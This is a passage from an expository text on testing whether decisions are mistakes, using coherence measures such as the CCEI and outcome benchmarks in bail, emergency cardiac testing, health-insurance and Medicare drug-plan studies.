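Among the 125 men for whom Berg and colleagues could compute both scores, the correlation between inconsistency and inaccuracy was practically zero (−0.042). The 24 men whose answers fit Bayes' rule perfectly included the two with the least accurate beliefs in the sample. The most consistent quarter were off by a factor of about 3.5 on the lifetime risks, compared with about 2.2 for the least consistent quarter.

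Consistency also didn't help predict who had taken a PSA test, but a doctor's influence did. Men who said a doctor had influenced them were 27 percentage points more likely to have taken the test than other men who gave similar answers to the remaining questions.

The study was large enough to detect a strong link but could have missed a weak one. Berg and colleagues calculate that they had a 96.7% chance of detecting a correlation of one third. By the same method, they had only about a 60% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2. They also urge caution in drawing conclusions about economic losses, because they did not measure how the men valued different treatments and outcomes.

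If a forecaster's probabilities are incoherent, some coherent set would be more accurate whatever happens, but the difference can be small. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and a 50% chance of no rain. One common scoring method squares the difference between each probability and the truth (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't) and adds the results, so lower scores are better. The forecaster scores 0.34 if it rains and 0.74 if it doesn't. Changing the probabilities to 60% and 40% makes them coherent and improves the score by 0.02 in either case. But a forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain and a 90% chance of no rain is also coherent and scores 1.62 if it rains, so in this example knowledge of the weather affects accuracy far more than coherence does.

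The same comparison matters to anyone who pools forecasts from many people and gives more weight to those with coherent probabilities. The weighting can help if the carelessness that makes someone's probabilities incoherent also makes them less accurate. In the prostate study, it would have given more weight to the men whose estimates were further off. Before using coherence weights, an organization should check that its coherent forecasters are more accurate on questions whose answers it already knows.

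### Consistency and wealth in the Netherlands

The best evidence that coherence tests predict something important comes from a study of Dutch households. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) report in *Who Is (More) Rational?* that a one standard deviation increase in a person's consistency is associated with 15 to 19% more household wealth. Their 2013 working paper of the same title describes how they measured this.

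They gave 1,182 adults from a representative panel 25 problems each. In each problem, the participant divided points between two accounts, and the computer then chose one account at random and paid only the points in it. The exchange rate between the accounts changed from problem to problem, as prices did between the shopper's two weeks. Participants did not learn which accounts the computer had chosen until the end, so they could not adjust their choices to earlier results. They then received €0.25 per point for one randomly chosen problem.

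The average CCEI was 0.881. Scores were 3.3 percentage points lower among people with low incomes than among those with high incomes, and 5.1 points lower among older people than among younger ones. The researchers then compared each household's wealth, excluding pensions, with the score of the member who handled its finances. Their main estimate, from 517 households, has the form

$$\ln(\text{wealth}) = 1.35 \times \text{CCEI} + \text{terms for income, education, age and so on}.$$

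According to this equation, a household whose financial decision-maker scores 0.95 has about 14% more wealth than a similar household whose decision-maker scores 0.85. If there were no real link, an estimate this far from zero would turn up less than 2% of the time. When the researchers measured wealth in euros instead of logarithms, that figure was 5.4%, so the evidence was somewhat weaker.

Choi and colleagues' estimate barely changed when they controlled for earlier income, tolerance for risk, conscientiousness and expectations of living to 80. It should have shrunk if consistent people were richer simply because they earned more or were more patient. Dropping education from the equation raised the estimate only from 1.35 to about 1.44. Households with more consistent decision-makers were also more likely to own their home, which Dutch tax law rewards. This suggests one way better decisions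 could have made them richer.

The link is very weak evidence about any particular household. In the wider group of 703 households with wealth data, the household a quarter of the way up the wealth ranking had €10,800 and the one three quarters of the way up had €242,100, about 22 times as much. An average difference of 15 to 19% is tiny compared with that range. An advisor who knew only someone's CCEI could not tell whether that person was managing money badly.

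### A cause or a symptom

Choi and colleagues think the CCEI measures a general ability to make decisions, which affects wealth through many choices outside the experiment. If it does measure that ability, the violations are a symptom of weaker decision-making, and removing them may not improve a person's finances. Choi and colleagues do not claim that inconsistency itself made Dutch households poorer.

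Participants could get a perfect CCEI of 1 by following a foolish rule, such as always putting everything in the second account, whatever the exchange rate. Suppose that putting everything in the first account yields 100 points there, while putting everything in the second yields only 50. Choosing the second account gives 50 points half the time and nothing otherwise. Putting 50 points in the first account and 25 in the second would give the same chance of 50 points, with 25 points instead of nothing the rest of the time.

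To catch such choices, the researchers computed a stricter score. They added a copy of each person's choices with the two accounts swapped, then tested the combined set. A person who cares only about the chances of different payouts should treat the accounts alike, so the swapped copy should cause no new contradictions. The average score fell to 0.733. Although the stricter score caught more bad choices, it had no clear link with wealth once the researchers had taken the ordinary CCEI into account. They suggest that it is a noisier measure of the same ability.

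Numeracy explains part of the link. Some participants had taken the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Each extra correct answer was associated with about 12% more wealth, and including the test results reduced the estimate for the CCEI somewhat. Three puzzles measure numeracy only roughly, so the estimate probably still includes some of its effect.

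Carelessness may explain another part. In a separate experiment on the same panel, von Gaudecker and colleagues (2011) estimated how often each person chose at random instead of according to their preferences. Among the 326 households with both measures, random choice that was one standard deviation lower was associated with 17% more wealth. When the researchers included this measure, the estimate for the CCEI became smaller and less certain. The time participants took had almost no correlation with their CCEI (−0.075), so hurrying does not seem to be the explanation, but people can spend a long time on a problem and still pay little attention to it.

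Wealth could also make people more consistent. People with savings to invest get practice at dividing money between risky options, which is what the experiment asked them to do. Controlling for income and education doesn't rule this out.

An experiment in Malawi comes closer to showing what causes consistency. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2018), in *The role of education interventions in improving economic rationality*, followed up a program that paid a year's school fees and a cash stipend for girls in randomly selected secondary school classrooms. The support was worth about $70 per student, according to *The Impact of Secondary Education on Economic Decision-Making in Malawi*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specializes in randomized trials. Four years later, the researchers asked the students who had been in 9th and 10th grade to divide money between risky payoffs and between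 earlier and later dates. These problems were modeled partly on the Dutch experiment, according to the study's entry in the AEA RCT Registry.

The students who received support in 9th grade made more consistent choices than their comparison group, by 3.3 percentage points for the risky payoffs and 3.1 points for the dates. They were also less likely to drop out and more likely to pass a national exam. J-PAL reports no effect on consistency among the 10th graders, whose schooling had not improved either. Changes in preferences, cognitive ability and personality explained only about a third of the improvement in consistency.

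The experiment assigned support to classrooms at random, so it is good evidence that the support made the younger students more consistent. It does not show that greater consistency will make them better off. Schooling could raise both consistency and later income without either one affecting the other. To test whether consistency itself helps, researchers would have to teach people to avoid axiom violations without improving their other skills, and then see whether they accumulate more money than a comparison group.

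Dominated options avoid much of this difficulty because the loss is visible in the choice itself. Agarwal and colleagues (2009), in a study that Choi and colleagues describe, examined how people used credit cards, including balance transfers, and identified choices that were plainly worse than an available alternative. Younger and older adults made these mistakes more often than middle-aged adults. In the Dutch experiment, by contrast, younger participants were more consistent than older ones. The two studies covered different people, but they suggest that a good CCEI doesn't guarantee that a young borrower is avoiding expensive debt. An advisor that can see the interest rates on someone's cards can check for such debt directly.

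## Testing choices against predicted outcomes

An outcome test chooses an outcome to measure, predicts it for the option a person chose and for each alternative, assigns a value to each prediction, and compares the values. An advisor runs a simple version when it compares the interest rates on someone's credit cards. Suppose a borrower carries a $5,000 balance for a year at 24%, although he could move it for free to a card that charges 12%. The predicted interest is $1,200 on his current card and $600 on the other. If each dollar of interest is valued as a one-dollar loss, his choice leaves him $600 worse off than switching would.

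This case is easy because both predictions follow from the card agreements, and hardly anyone has a reason to prefer paying more interest. But most important choices have uncertain results, and the tester often never learns what the other choice would have led to.

### One premium, three verdicts

Suppose every household in a town has $100,000 and a 1% chance of losing $50,000 of it in the coming year. An insurer offers full cover for $600, and they all buy it.

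Households that pay $600 to insure against a 1% chance of losing $50,000 give up $100 on average, because their expected loss is $500. All of them are making a mistake if we judge them by expected money. If we judge them by what happened, the 99% who had no loss to claim for made a mistake, but they couldn't have known that in advance.

Expected utility can give a different verdict, because a large loss may hurt more than its size in dollars suggests. Under logarithmic utility, for example, losing half your wealth costs as much utility as doubling it would add. The most that a household should pay for cover is the premium *P* that makes buying exactly as good as running the risk:

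$$\ln(100{,}000 - P) = 0.99\,\ln(100{,}000) + 0.01\,\ln(50{,}000).$$

This gives a *P* of about $691, so at $600 none of the buyers made a mistake. The answer also depends on wealth. For a household with $200,000 and the same utility function, the cover is worth about $575, so buying it at $600 would be an error.

Expected utility is the best of these standards for a choice like this one, but someone has to pick the utility function. To respect the household's own attitude to risk, a tester could estimate the function from other choices the household has made. That works only if those choices are consistent enough to fit some utility function, so the tester may need to test coherence before testing outcomes.

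Actual outcomes are still useful for checking the predictions. If 3% of the town's households lost $50,000 each year, the 1% estimate was wrong and the expected loss was $1,500. The average over thousands of households is a better check than one household's result, which is mostly luck. Researchers who look for mistakes by judges and doctors rely on such averages.

### What the records leave out

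An uninsured house is about as likely to burn down as an insured one, and a tester can count fires in both. Bail decisions are harder to test. A judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, partly by predicting whether the defendant will return to court. The court records when a released defendant doesn't appear, but nobody finds out what a detained defendant would have done.

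Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the data contain an outcome only for people who received one of the options. A tester might assume that detained defendants are no riskier than released ones with similar records. If the judge was good at identifying risky defendants, that assumption will make her look too harsh.

A judge may also have aims that the measure omits. If she cares about violence as well as court attendance, she may detain someone who would certainly have turned up, and a tester who counts only missed court dates will score this as a mistake. She may also have private information (facts missing from the records), such as whether the defendant's family came to the hearing. Any of these gaps can make a sensible decision look like an error, so a disagreement between a judge and a statistical model is weak evidence of which one is right.

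### Bail decisions

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared New York City judges with an algorithm that predicts what defendants will do if released. The city assigns cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants, and the paper used this to deal with selective labels.

Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80 of 100. Researchers can use the algorithm to pick the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 for detention. They know how the remaining 80 behaved because the lenient judge released them. If fewer of these 80 missed court than of the strict judge's 80, the algorithm chose better at the same release rate. The comparison requires no guesses about how jailed defendants would have behaved. But it can only show what happens when an algorithm makes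 a lenient judge's decisions stricter, and it gives no information about defendants whom every judge detains.

In one of their simulations, Kleinberg and colleagues estimate that following the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. To check whether this comparison left out any of the judges' aims, they looked at other outcomes judges might care about. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and so did racial disparities. This makes it hard to argue that the judges were accepting more missed court dates to prevent violence.

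No list of aims is complete, though. HRDAG's *How Causal Analysis Confirmed Impact of Cash Bail on Verdicts* (2025), a summary from a group that analyzes human rights data, reports that people who can't post bail are 34% more likely to be found guilty than those who go free before trial. A measure that counts only missed court dates and crimes leaves out this harm. Including it would strengthen the case for using the algorithm to jail fewer people, but not the case for using it to reduce crime at the same jailing rate.

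To test whether private information helped the judges, Kleinberg and colleagues built a second model, which predicts a judge's decisions instead of a defendant's behavior. It uses only recorded facts, so it leaves out whatever the judge noticed in the courtroom, along with her mood that day. If the things she noticed had improved her decisions, she should have done better than the model. But the decisions the model predicted were better than the ones judges actually made, and the researchers conclude that judges treat noise as signal. This finding is about judges overall, and a particular judge may still have noticed something important about a particular defendant.

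### Testing for heart attacks

Emergency room doctors face a similar problem when a patient arrives with chest pain or nausea. A blocked artery can kill, but testing for one costs thousands of dollars, and the definitive test is invasive. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, studied 246,265 visits to a leading hospital's emergency department. They built an algorithm that predicts, from what the hospital knew when the patient arrived, whether a test would lead to treatment for a blockage. They then examined its predictions on patients whose records they had not used to build it.

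For patients whom doctors did test, the outcome is on record. The tests looked worthwhile on average, at $89,714 for each year of life saved, but the cost varied widely with predicted risk. Testing the fifth of patients with the lowest predicted risk cost $1,352,466 per year of life saved, while testing the highest-risk fifth cost $46,017. About 62% of the tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life saved, a common cutoff for cost-effectiveness in medicine.

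The selective labels problem returns for untested patients. Doctors tested only 38.3% of the patients in the highest-risk group, but that does not by itself show neglect. If the algorithm's predictions were right, the untested high-risk patients had 2,738 blockages that a test would have found, compared with the 266 that doctors did find. Mullainathan and Obermeyer think this implausible and show one reason why the predictions were too high. Doctors were using relevant information from the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, which the algorithm's data did not include. Among patients with ECGs on file, adding the ECGs lowered the predicted risk for 97.5% of them and for every one of the highest-risk patients who went untested.

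Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore looked for an outcome they could observe without a test. An untreated blockage tends to cause further trouble within weeks, such as a dangerous heart rhythm or death. Guidelines advise doctors to consider testing when the risk of such an event within 30 days exceeds 2%. The rate among all untested patients was 1.1%, so the doctors were right to leave most of them untested. In the highest-risk group, however, it was 15.6%. About 7% of untested patients belonged to groups whose rates were high enough to justify considering a test. The true rates may be higher, because apart from deaths the researchers could count only events that brought patients back to the same health system.

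Two facts count against the possibility that the doctors recognized the danger but decided these patients were too frail for treatment. Such decisions would be another case of the omitted-aims problem, since the aim is to help the patient and not to find blockages. But the untested high-risk patients were 58.5 years old on average, about the same as the tested ones, while patients with a recorded reason not to treat them averaged 68.5. Many of the untested high-risk patients also never had an ECG, a cheap and harmless test that doctors order for anyone they suspect of heart trouble, including people they couldn't treat.

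The strongest evidence comes from staff schedules. Staff on some shifts order more tests than staff on others, and which shift a patient gets is nearly random. High-risk patients who arrived during the shifts with the most testing were 2.5 percentage points less likely to die in the following year, a relative reduction of 32%. Across all patients, the extra testing had no clear effect on health. This comparison measures the difference that the alternative would have made, as the four-step procedure requires. Frail patients and patients with reassuring ECGs should be about equally common on every shift, so neither group can easily explain the result.

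Payment for each test would explain why doctors test too many patients, but not why they also miss the patients who need a test most. A doctor who overvalues testing should still start with the patients at highest risk, so testing low-risk patients while passing over high-risk ones is a mistake under a wide range of values. The economist Ashesh Rambachan turned this idea into a general test for such mistakes.

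### Could any set of values explain the decisions?

A tester who pools the decisions of many judges can mistake a difference in values for an error. Suppose a strict judge detains defendants with a 25% risk of missing court, while a lenient one releases defendants with a 35% risk. The pooled decisions seem wrong because the higher-risk defendants go free, but each judge may be applying her own standard perfectly. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) points out that Kleinberg and colleagues could draw conclusions about judges' decision-making only by assuming that all judges had the same values and the same quality of private information. He tests each judge separately and allows her values and information to differ from other judges'.

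The tester first decides which recorded facts may affect the judge's values and which may affect only her predictions. A judge might be lenient with young defendants whatever their risk, but consider missed court dates only as evidence that the defendant will miss another one. Economists call this assumption an exclusion restriction because it excludes some facts from the utility function.

The tester then specifies a class of utility functions. In the simplest version, the judge bears a cost *a* if she releases someone who misses court and a cost *b* if she detains someone who would have appeared. If the chance of missing court is *p*, releasing costs her *pa* on average and detaining costs (1 − *p*)*b*, so she should release whenever

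$$p < \frac{b}{a+b}.$$

If a judge gives a missed appearance a weight of 7 and a needless detention a weight of 3, with higher weights meaning worse outcomes, she should release every defendant whose risk of missing court is below 30%. The tester doesn't need to know this threshold, and it may differ between young and old defendants. But it must be the same for all defendants who share the facts that may affect her weights.

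Next the tester uses the random assignment of cases again to work out the highest possible risk among the people the judge detained. Suppose a lenient judge gets 100 young defendants with good records and releases 95, of whom 8 miss court. Even if all 5 he detained would have missed court too, at most 13 in 100 such defendants would miss court if released. The judge being tested gets 100 similar defendants and releases 75, of whom 7 miss court. So at most 6 (13 minus 7) of the 25 she detained would have missed court, a rate of 24%.

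Finally, the tester compares the groups. Suppose that among young defendants with bad records, 35% of those our judge released missed court. If her predictions were accurate and she released only people whose risk was below her threshold, the threshold must be at least 35%. But she also detained young defendants with good records, whose average risk was at most 24%, so the threshold can be no higher than 24%. No threshold satisfies both conditions. In general, a judge passes if, among defendants who are alike in the facts that may affect her values,

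$$\text{highest rate in any released group} \;\le\; \text{lowest upper bound for any detained group}.$$

Private information from the courtroom can't justify the judge's choices. If she used it accurately, the people she released in each group should on average fall below her threshold, and the people she detained should fall above it. Detaining ten of the released defendants with bad records would have prevented 3.5 missed appearances on average, while releasing ten of the detained defendants with good records would have added at most 2.4. Making both changes would have kept the same number of people in jail and reduced missed appearances.

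The test needs both of its main assumptions. If every recorded fact could affect the judge's values, each group could have its own threshold and nearly any pattern of decisions would pass. If the tester knew nothing about the people in jail, the judge could claim that all of them would have missed court. The exclusion restriction helps determine which choices count as inconsistent, as does the decision whether "the last apple" is a different option from "one of two apples", and it has the same weakness. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, concede that unrecorded family circumstances could mislead them. For example, a single parent might be more likely to miss court, and a judge might also think it worse to jail a single parent. She would then release some high-risk defendants for a reason that the test rules out.

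### Results from New York

Rambachan and Ludwig applied the test in a paper for the University of Chicago Crime Lab, a research center. They examined the 25 judges who heard the most cases between November 2008 and November 2013, 243,118 cases in total. They used a model to sort the defendants into ten bands by predicted risk of failing to appear, then compared the bands for each judge. Rambachan's article draws on the same analysis, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

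At the usual 5% level of significance, 12 to 14 of the 25 judges failed, depending on which facts the researchers allowed to affect a judge's values. Testing 25 perfect judges at that level would flag about one by chance, so they also applied a stricter correction for the number of tests:

| Facts that may affect the judge's values | Judges who failed after correction |
|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| Race | 24% |
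| Race and age | 20% |
| Race and felony charge | 32% |

Rambachan's headline result, that at least 20% of judges make systematic prediction mistakes, comes from the lowest figure in the table. The 20% is a minimum because a judge passes if any combination of allowed values and private information, however far-fetched, could explain her decisions.

The largest violations all involved defendants in the two lowest or two highest risk bands. When the researchers tested only the six middle bands, every judge passed. Where the estimates were precise enough to tell, the judges who failed had underreacted to risk, treating very safe and very risky defendants as more alike than they were.

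Rambachan and Ludwig also calculated how many cases they would have to set aside before some utility function could explain the rest. For the median judge who failed at the 5% level, this was about 31% of cases when race and age could affect her values, and about 24% when race and the felony charge could. Like the CCEI, these figures measure how far a judge is from passing.

The share of judges who failed the test depended heavily on how the outcome was defined. When the researchers counted either a missed court date or a new arrest as a bad outcome, at least 64% of judges failed. When they treated missed court dates, nonviolent crime and violent crime as separate outcomes and let each judge weigh them as she liked, at least 20% failed. Much of the apparent error under the combined measure may therefore be disagreement about how bad each outcome is. A test that allows judges a wider range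 of values counts fewer decisions as mistakes, but the mistakes it does find are more credible.

All of this concerns judges before New York changed its bail law in 2019. The Crime Lab also analyzed arrest records for the tool that the city uses to advise judges, according to the Mayor's Office of Criminal Justice's *Algorithm Helps New York Decide Who Goes Free Before Trial*. This connection is a reason for a team with no ties to the tool to repeat the analysis, though it is no reason to doubt the statistics.

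Rambachan's test combines the two benchmarks. Like GARP, it checks for contradictions between decisions that no utility function in a broad class could explain, so the tester doesn't have to specify how bad a needless detention is. Like an outcome benchmark, it requires the decision-maker's beliefs to match the facts. The gambler who thinks a fair coin lands heads 90% of the time passes an ordinary coherence test but would fail one that requires accurate probabilities.

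Combining them also makes the result easier to act on. The tea and coffee shopper may have had reasons for her timing, but a judge who fails Rambachan's test could have had fewer missed appearances with the same number of people in jail. That would be an improvement whatever weights she puts on the two errors. As with the shopper, though, the test doesn't show which of the conflicting choices was wrong. If the judge's true threshold is 20%, she may have been right to detain the defendants with good records, and her mistake was to release the others.

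### The case against predictive optimization

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) argues that it is presumptively illegitimate to use machine learning to predict individuals' future outcomes and then make decisions about them based on those predictions. A tester who can predict outcomes well enough to find mistakes may be tempted to do this. The paper collects 47 examples and studies eight with especially serious consequences, including bail, hiring and lending. In each of the eight, it finds at least partial evidence for all seven of its objections. The eight were chosen for their importance, so they don't show that every predictive tool fails, but several of the objections apply equally to a tool that only flags mistakes.

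Wang and colleagues' most important objection is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A forecast is enough to decide whether to carry an umbrella, because carrying one doesn't affect whether it rains. The researchers say they found no real policy problem this simple. One hospital algorithm predicted a low risk of readmission for patients with asthma, but these patients did well because doctors tended to send them to intensive care. A tester who used this algorithm as an outcome benchmark would wrongly flag intensive care for these patients as a waste. To avoid such errors, the tester must predict what each option would cause, which usually takes an experiment or something close to one, like the staff schedules in the heart-attack study.

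Another objection is that developers often can't measure the outcome they care about, so they substitute one they can. Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but the data record who was arrested. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* cites evidence that the gap between offending and arrest is not random, so collecting more data won't remove it. Wang and colleagues add that heavy policing makes arrest a biased measure for Black people in particular, which affects who bears the errors. Measures also become less reliable when people have a reason to game them, and the same risk applies to an AI system trained to score well on them.

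Predictions may also be much less accurate than their developers claim. Epic, a health technology company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It reported an accuracy score of 0.76 to 0.83, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A 2021 study found a score of 0.63. The model that Rambachan and Ludwig used to sort defendants scored about 0.69 on the same kind of scale. That is good enough to compare the average risk of large groups, which is all their test requires, but it would be a poor basis for telling a judge that she was wrong about a particular defendant.

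In *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica replies to those who reject formal measures of good decisions altogether. She argues that anyone who calls a decision good or bad is assuming some goal, and that a formal analysis only makes the goal explicit. If people disagree about the utility function, analysts can work out the results for a whole class of utility functions. This is a good defense of Rambachan's approach, but it does not answer Wang and colleagues' point about causes, because an analyst can state a goal clearly and still be wrong about which option would achieve it.

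Rambachan's simulations suggest that finding mistakes in judges' decisions does not justify handing all of those decisions to a statistical rule. He compared the judges who failed his test with statistical rules, scoring each by a weighted total of detentions and missed court appearances and assuming the worst about whatever the data could not show. Under some weights, replacing those judges in every case made results up to 25% worse. Replacing them only for defendants in the lowest and highest risk bands, where they had made their mistakes, never made results worse and improved them by up to 20%.

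Wang and colleagues want the burden of proof to fall on developers to show that a predictive tool does no harm, not on critics to show that it does. This is also a reasonable demand for a tool that flags mistakes. A hospital that wanted to alert doctors to high-risk patients who haven't been tested could meet much of this demand by turning the alerts on for randomly chosen shifts and counting deaths over the following year.

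## A worked case of both tests: choosing a health insurance plan

Health insurance suits both tests because the selective labels problem, which makes bail decisions so hard to judge, is much smaller here. Anyone who knows a family's medical bills for the year can use each plan's rules to calculate what the family would have paid under it. The calculation assumes the family would have had the same treatment under every plan, which is only roughly true because people tend to buy more care when insurance covers more of the cost. Software already does this calculation for people choosing a plan.

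### Two plans and two prices

Suppose an employer offers two health plans that cover the same doctors and treatments. Each has a deductible, the amount an employee must pay toward the year's medical bills before the insurer pays the rest. The first plan has a $1,000 deductible. The second has a $500 deductible but costs $700 more in premiums. The table shows what an employee would pay in a year, leaving out the shared premium. The last column shows the second plan if its extra premium were $300.

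| Medical bills | $1,000 deductible | $500 deductible, $700 extra premium | $500 deductible, $300 extra premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $700 | $300 |
| $500 | $500 | $1,200 | $800 |
| $800 | $800 | $1,200 | $800 |
| $1,000 or more | $1,000 | $1,200 | $800 |

The plan with the lower deductible costs $700 more in premiums and can save the employee at most $500, so she loses at least $200 by choosing it, however sick she gets. The plan is therefore a dominated option, and choosing it is a mistake under both benchmarks. We can establish this without forecasting her health or estimating her attitude to risk.

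She might reply that she could never find $1,000 at once, whereas the premium comes out of her paycheck a little at a time. Yearly totals leave out this difficulty, but the lower deductible helps her with it only if a large bill arrives early in the year. If she put the $700 aside as she earned it, she would need only $300 more to pay a $1,000 bill at the end of the year, compared with $500 under the other plan.

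At $300, neither plan dominates the other. The lower deductible saves her up to $200 if her bills exceed $800 and costs her up to $300 more if they don't. A single choice between these plans can't break the dominance rule or contradict another choice. Her choices over several years could be inconsistent, for example if she paid $300 for the lower deductible one year and refused it at $200 the next, when nothing else had changed. But a healthy employee who pays the extra $300 every year for decades is consistent.

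An outcome test can still show whether her choice is a mistake. Suppose that each year she has either no medical bills or more than $1,000 of them. The lower deductible then saves money on average only if the chance of large bills is above 60%. If the chance is 50%, it costs her $50 more on average, but narrows the range of what she might pay from $0–$1,000 to $300–$800. Under logarithmic utility, someone with $50,000 would pay only about $2 for that extra certainty, and only someone with less than $2,400 would pay $50. Choosing the lower deductible is therefore a mistake for most people with that utility function, unless they know something about their health that the 50% estimate leaves out, such as a planned operation.

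### Employees who chose dominated plans

Real employees face choices like the first one. In *Choose to Lose*, Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor (2017) studied 23,894 employees of a US firm whose plans differed only in premiums and how they split medical costs with the employee. Nearly every plan with a lower deductible was dominated by an otherwise identical plan with a higher one. Most employees chose a dominated plan, and their excess spending equaled 24% of their plans' premiums. Low-income employees were more likely to make this mistake, and most employees did not switch to a better plan the next year.

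The researchers then used hypothetical choices to test several explanations, and they blamed a poor understanding of health insurance. The size and complexity of the menu were not the main cause, and neither was an informed wish to avoid high deductibles, which would have been the best defense of the employees' choices. It is therefore plausible that many employees would have endorsed a correction if someone had shown them the arithmetic.

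*Links Between Puzzles in Household Finance* (2024) cites two other studies, from 2013 and 2017, in which many people also chose dominated health plans. Liu and Sydnor (2022), in *Dominated Options in Health-Insurance Plans*, estimate that the high-deductible plan financially dominates the low-deductible one at roughly half of firms. Choosing the high-deductible plan typically saves more than $500 a year, often without added financial risk.

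Liu and Sydnor suggest that such prices can arise without anyone intending them. Plans with low deductibles often cost employers much more per person, and employers pass the difference on in premiums. If sicker employees prefer low deductibles, the premium gap will reflect their larger medical bills as well as the better cover, and it can easily exceed the most that the better cover could save an employee.

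### Medicare drug plans

Most choices between plans are less clear-cut. In 2006, Medicare, the US public insurance program for people over 65, began offering prescription drug insurance, called Part D, through private companies. A typical older person could choose from more than 40 stand-alone plans. The plans differed in their premiums, their deductibles, the drugs they covered and how they treated the "donut hole", a range of yearly drug spending in which the standard plan paid nothing.

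In *Choice Inconsistencies among the Elderly*, Abaluck and Gruber (2011) used pharmacy records to examine 477,393 people's choices in the program's first year. They built a calculator, modeled on the one on Medicare's website, to work out what each person's prescriptions would have cost under every available plan. To estimate how uncertain those costs were, they grouped people with similar drug use in 2005 and measured how much costs varied among 200 members of the same group in 2006.

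Only 12.2% of people had chosen the cheapest plan, and on average people could have cut their spending under the program by 30.9%. Some may have paid more to protect themselves against a year of high costs, so Abaluck and Gruber repeated the comparison using only plans whose costs varied no more than those of the chosen plan. More than 70% of people could still have paid less, and the typical saving was 23.3%.

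A plan with lower average costs and no more variability can still cost more in some circumstances. For example, it might charge less for a person's current drugs but more for a drug she turns out to need in October. Whether one plan dominates another in this test therefore depends on forecasts, unlike in the deductible example.

Abaluck and Gruber also estimated how much weight people gave to different features of a plan. In simplified form, their model says that the value a person places on a plan is

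$$\beta_0\,(\text{premium}) + \beta_1\,(\text{expected out-of-pocket cost}) + \beta_2\,(\text{variance of cost}) + \lambda\,(\text{other financial features}) + \delta\,(\text{quality}) + \varepsilon.$$

The last term, ε, covers whatever else affects the choice. If people understand their options, a dollar of premium should count the same as a dollar they expect to pay at the pharmacy, so β₀ should equal β₁. Financial features such as the deductible should matter only through their effect on a person's own costs and risk, so λ should be zero. People who dislike risk should avoid variable costs, so β₂ should be negative.

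The choices failed all three conditions. People gave far more weight to premiums than to expected out-of-pocket costs, valued features such as donut-hole coverage more than those features benefited them, and gave almost no weight to reducing risk. The finding about risk was the least robust. In later estimates from more complete data, a dollar of premium counted about as much as $4.60 in out-of-pocket costs. Someone with those weights would turn down a plan that charged $100 more in premium but saved $300 at the pharmacy, and so lose $200.

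The first condition resembles a coherence test, since it requires people to treat one dollar like another. But applying it means predicting what each person will spend on drugs. It also describes average weights across many people, so it can't show that any particular person made a mistake. *Heterogeneity in Choice Inconsistencies Among the Elderly* (2011), a companion paper by the same economists, found that people underweighted out-of-pocket costs regardless of their age, gender or predicted drug spending.

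### The objection and the reply

In a comment on the work, also titled *Choice Inconsistencies among the Elderly*, Ketcham, Kuminoff and Powers (2016) argue that the choices can be explained both by a model of people with psychological biases and by a standard model of people without them. Using government records, they find that 79% of choices from 2006 to 2010 satisfied basic axioms of consumer theory. They argue that harmful mistakes may be smaller and rarer than Abaluck and Gruber had concluded, but do not claim that people always chose well.

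Their axiom test extends the dominance test to more features of a plan. It counts a choice as a mistake only if another plan was better on every feature. Abaluck and Gruber (2016), in a reply with the same title, object that the test detects fewer mistakes as the list of features grows. Choosing a plan that costs thousands of dollars more than another passes the test if its quality rating is very slightly higher. If brand is on the list and people may value it as much as they like, choosing the wrong company never counts as a mistake.

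This is the low-power problem that lets a coin flipper pass a transitivity test. Abaluck and Gruber illustrate it with people who could have chosen a dominated plan within a single brand, judged by average cost and variance. In 2006, 38% of them chose one and so failed the test, but 46% would have failed if they had chosen at random. The 79% figure is likewise hard to interpret without knowing how random choices would have done on the same test.

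Ketcham and colleagues also calculated how much people would have to value unmeasured features, such as a trusted brand, for their choices to make sense. The median amount was only $47. Abaluck and Gruber reply with an example in which a person chooses plan A over two others. Plan B costs $10 less than A and offers slightly better protection against risk, while plan C costs $300 less and offers the same protection as A. Under the method that produced the $47 figure, the choice makes sense if the person values something about A at $10.

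But she also turned down C, so she must value A's unmeasured features at more than $300 compared with C's. This is true even if she prefers B's protection to C's savings. For B to be as good as C, its extra protection would have to be worth $290 to her. By choosing A over B, she would then give up that $290 of protection plus $10, which is again $300. Abaluck and Gruber are right about this, and they calculate a median saving of $166, and a mean of $246, from plans whose costs are no more variable.

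They also concede an error. In the 2011 data, about 10% of people bought donut-hole coverage whether their drug spending was high or low, which suggested that people were ignoring their needs. But the government records show that people with higher spending were more likely to buy it. Even so, 14.6% of people would have saved money with this coverage, and only 22% of that group chose it. The others lost $590 on average. About half of the people who would have saved could have predicted the savings when they enrolled, but only 24% of those who could bought the coverage, so bad luck explains little of the loss.

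### What a trusted brand is worth

The two teams' most important disagreement is about which reasons for a choice should count. People may prefer a company because it answers the phone, has a pharmacy nearby or makes it easy to order drugs by mail. They may also choose it because it is the only name they recognize. The records show which company people chose but not why, so the omitted-aims problem arises here too.

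The two teams' estimates of the loss, as a percentage of costs, show how much depends on this decision. Each team ran its model with two ways of identifying a brand. The middle column treats the unexplained part of each choice (ε) as irrelevant to the person's welfare, and the right-hand column treats it as a genuine preference:

| Estimate | Unexplained part ignored | Unexplained part respected |
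|---|---|---|
| Ketcham and colleagues, brand identified by contract | 27.8% | 9.2% |
| Ketcham and colleagues, brand identified by name | 38.9% | 7.4% |
| Abaluck and Gruber, brand identified by contract | 19.8% | 16.5% |
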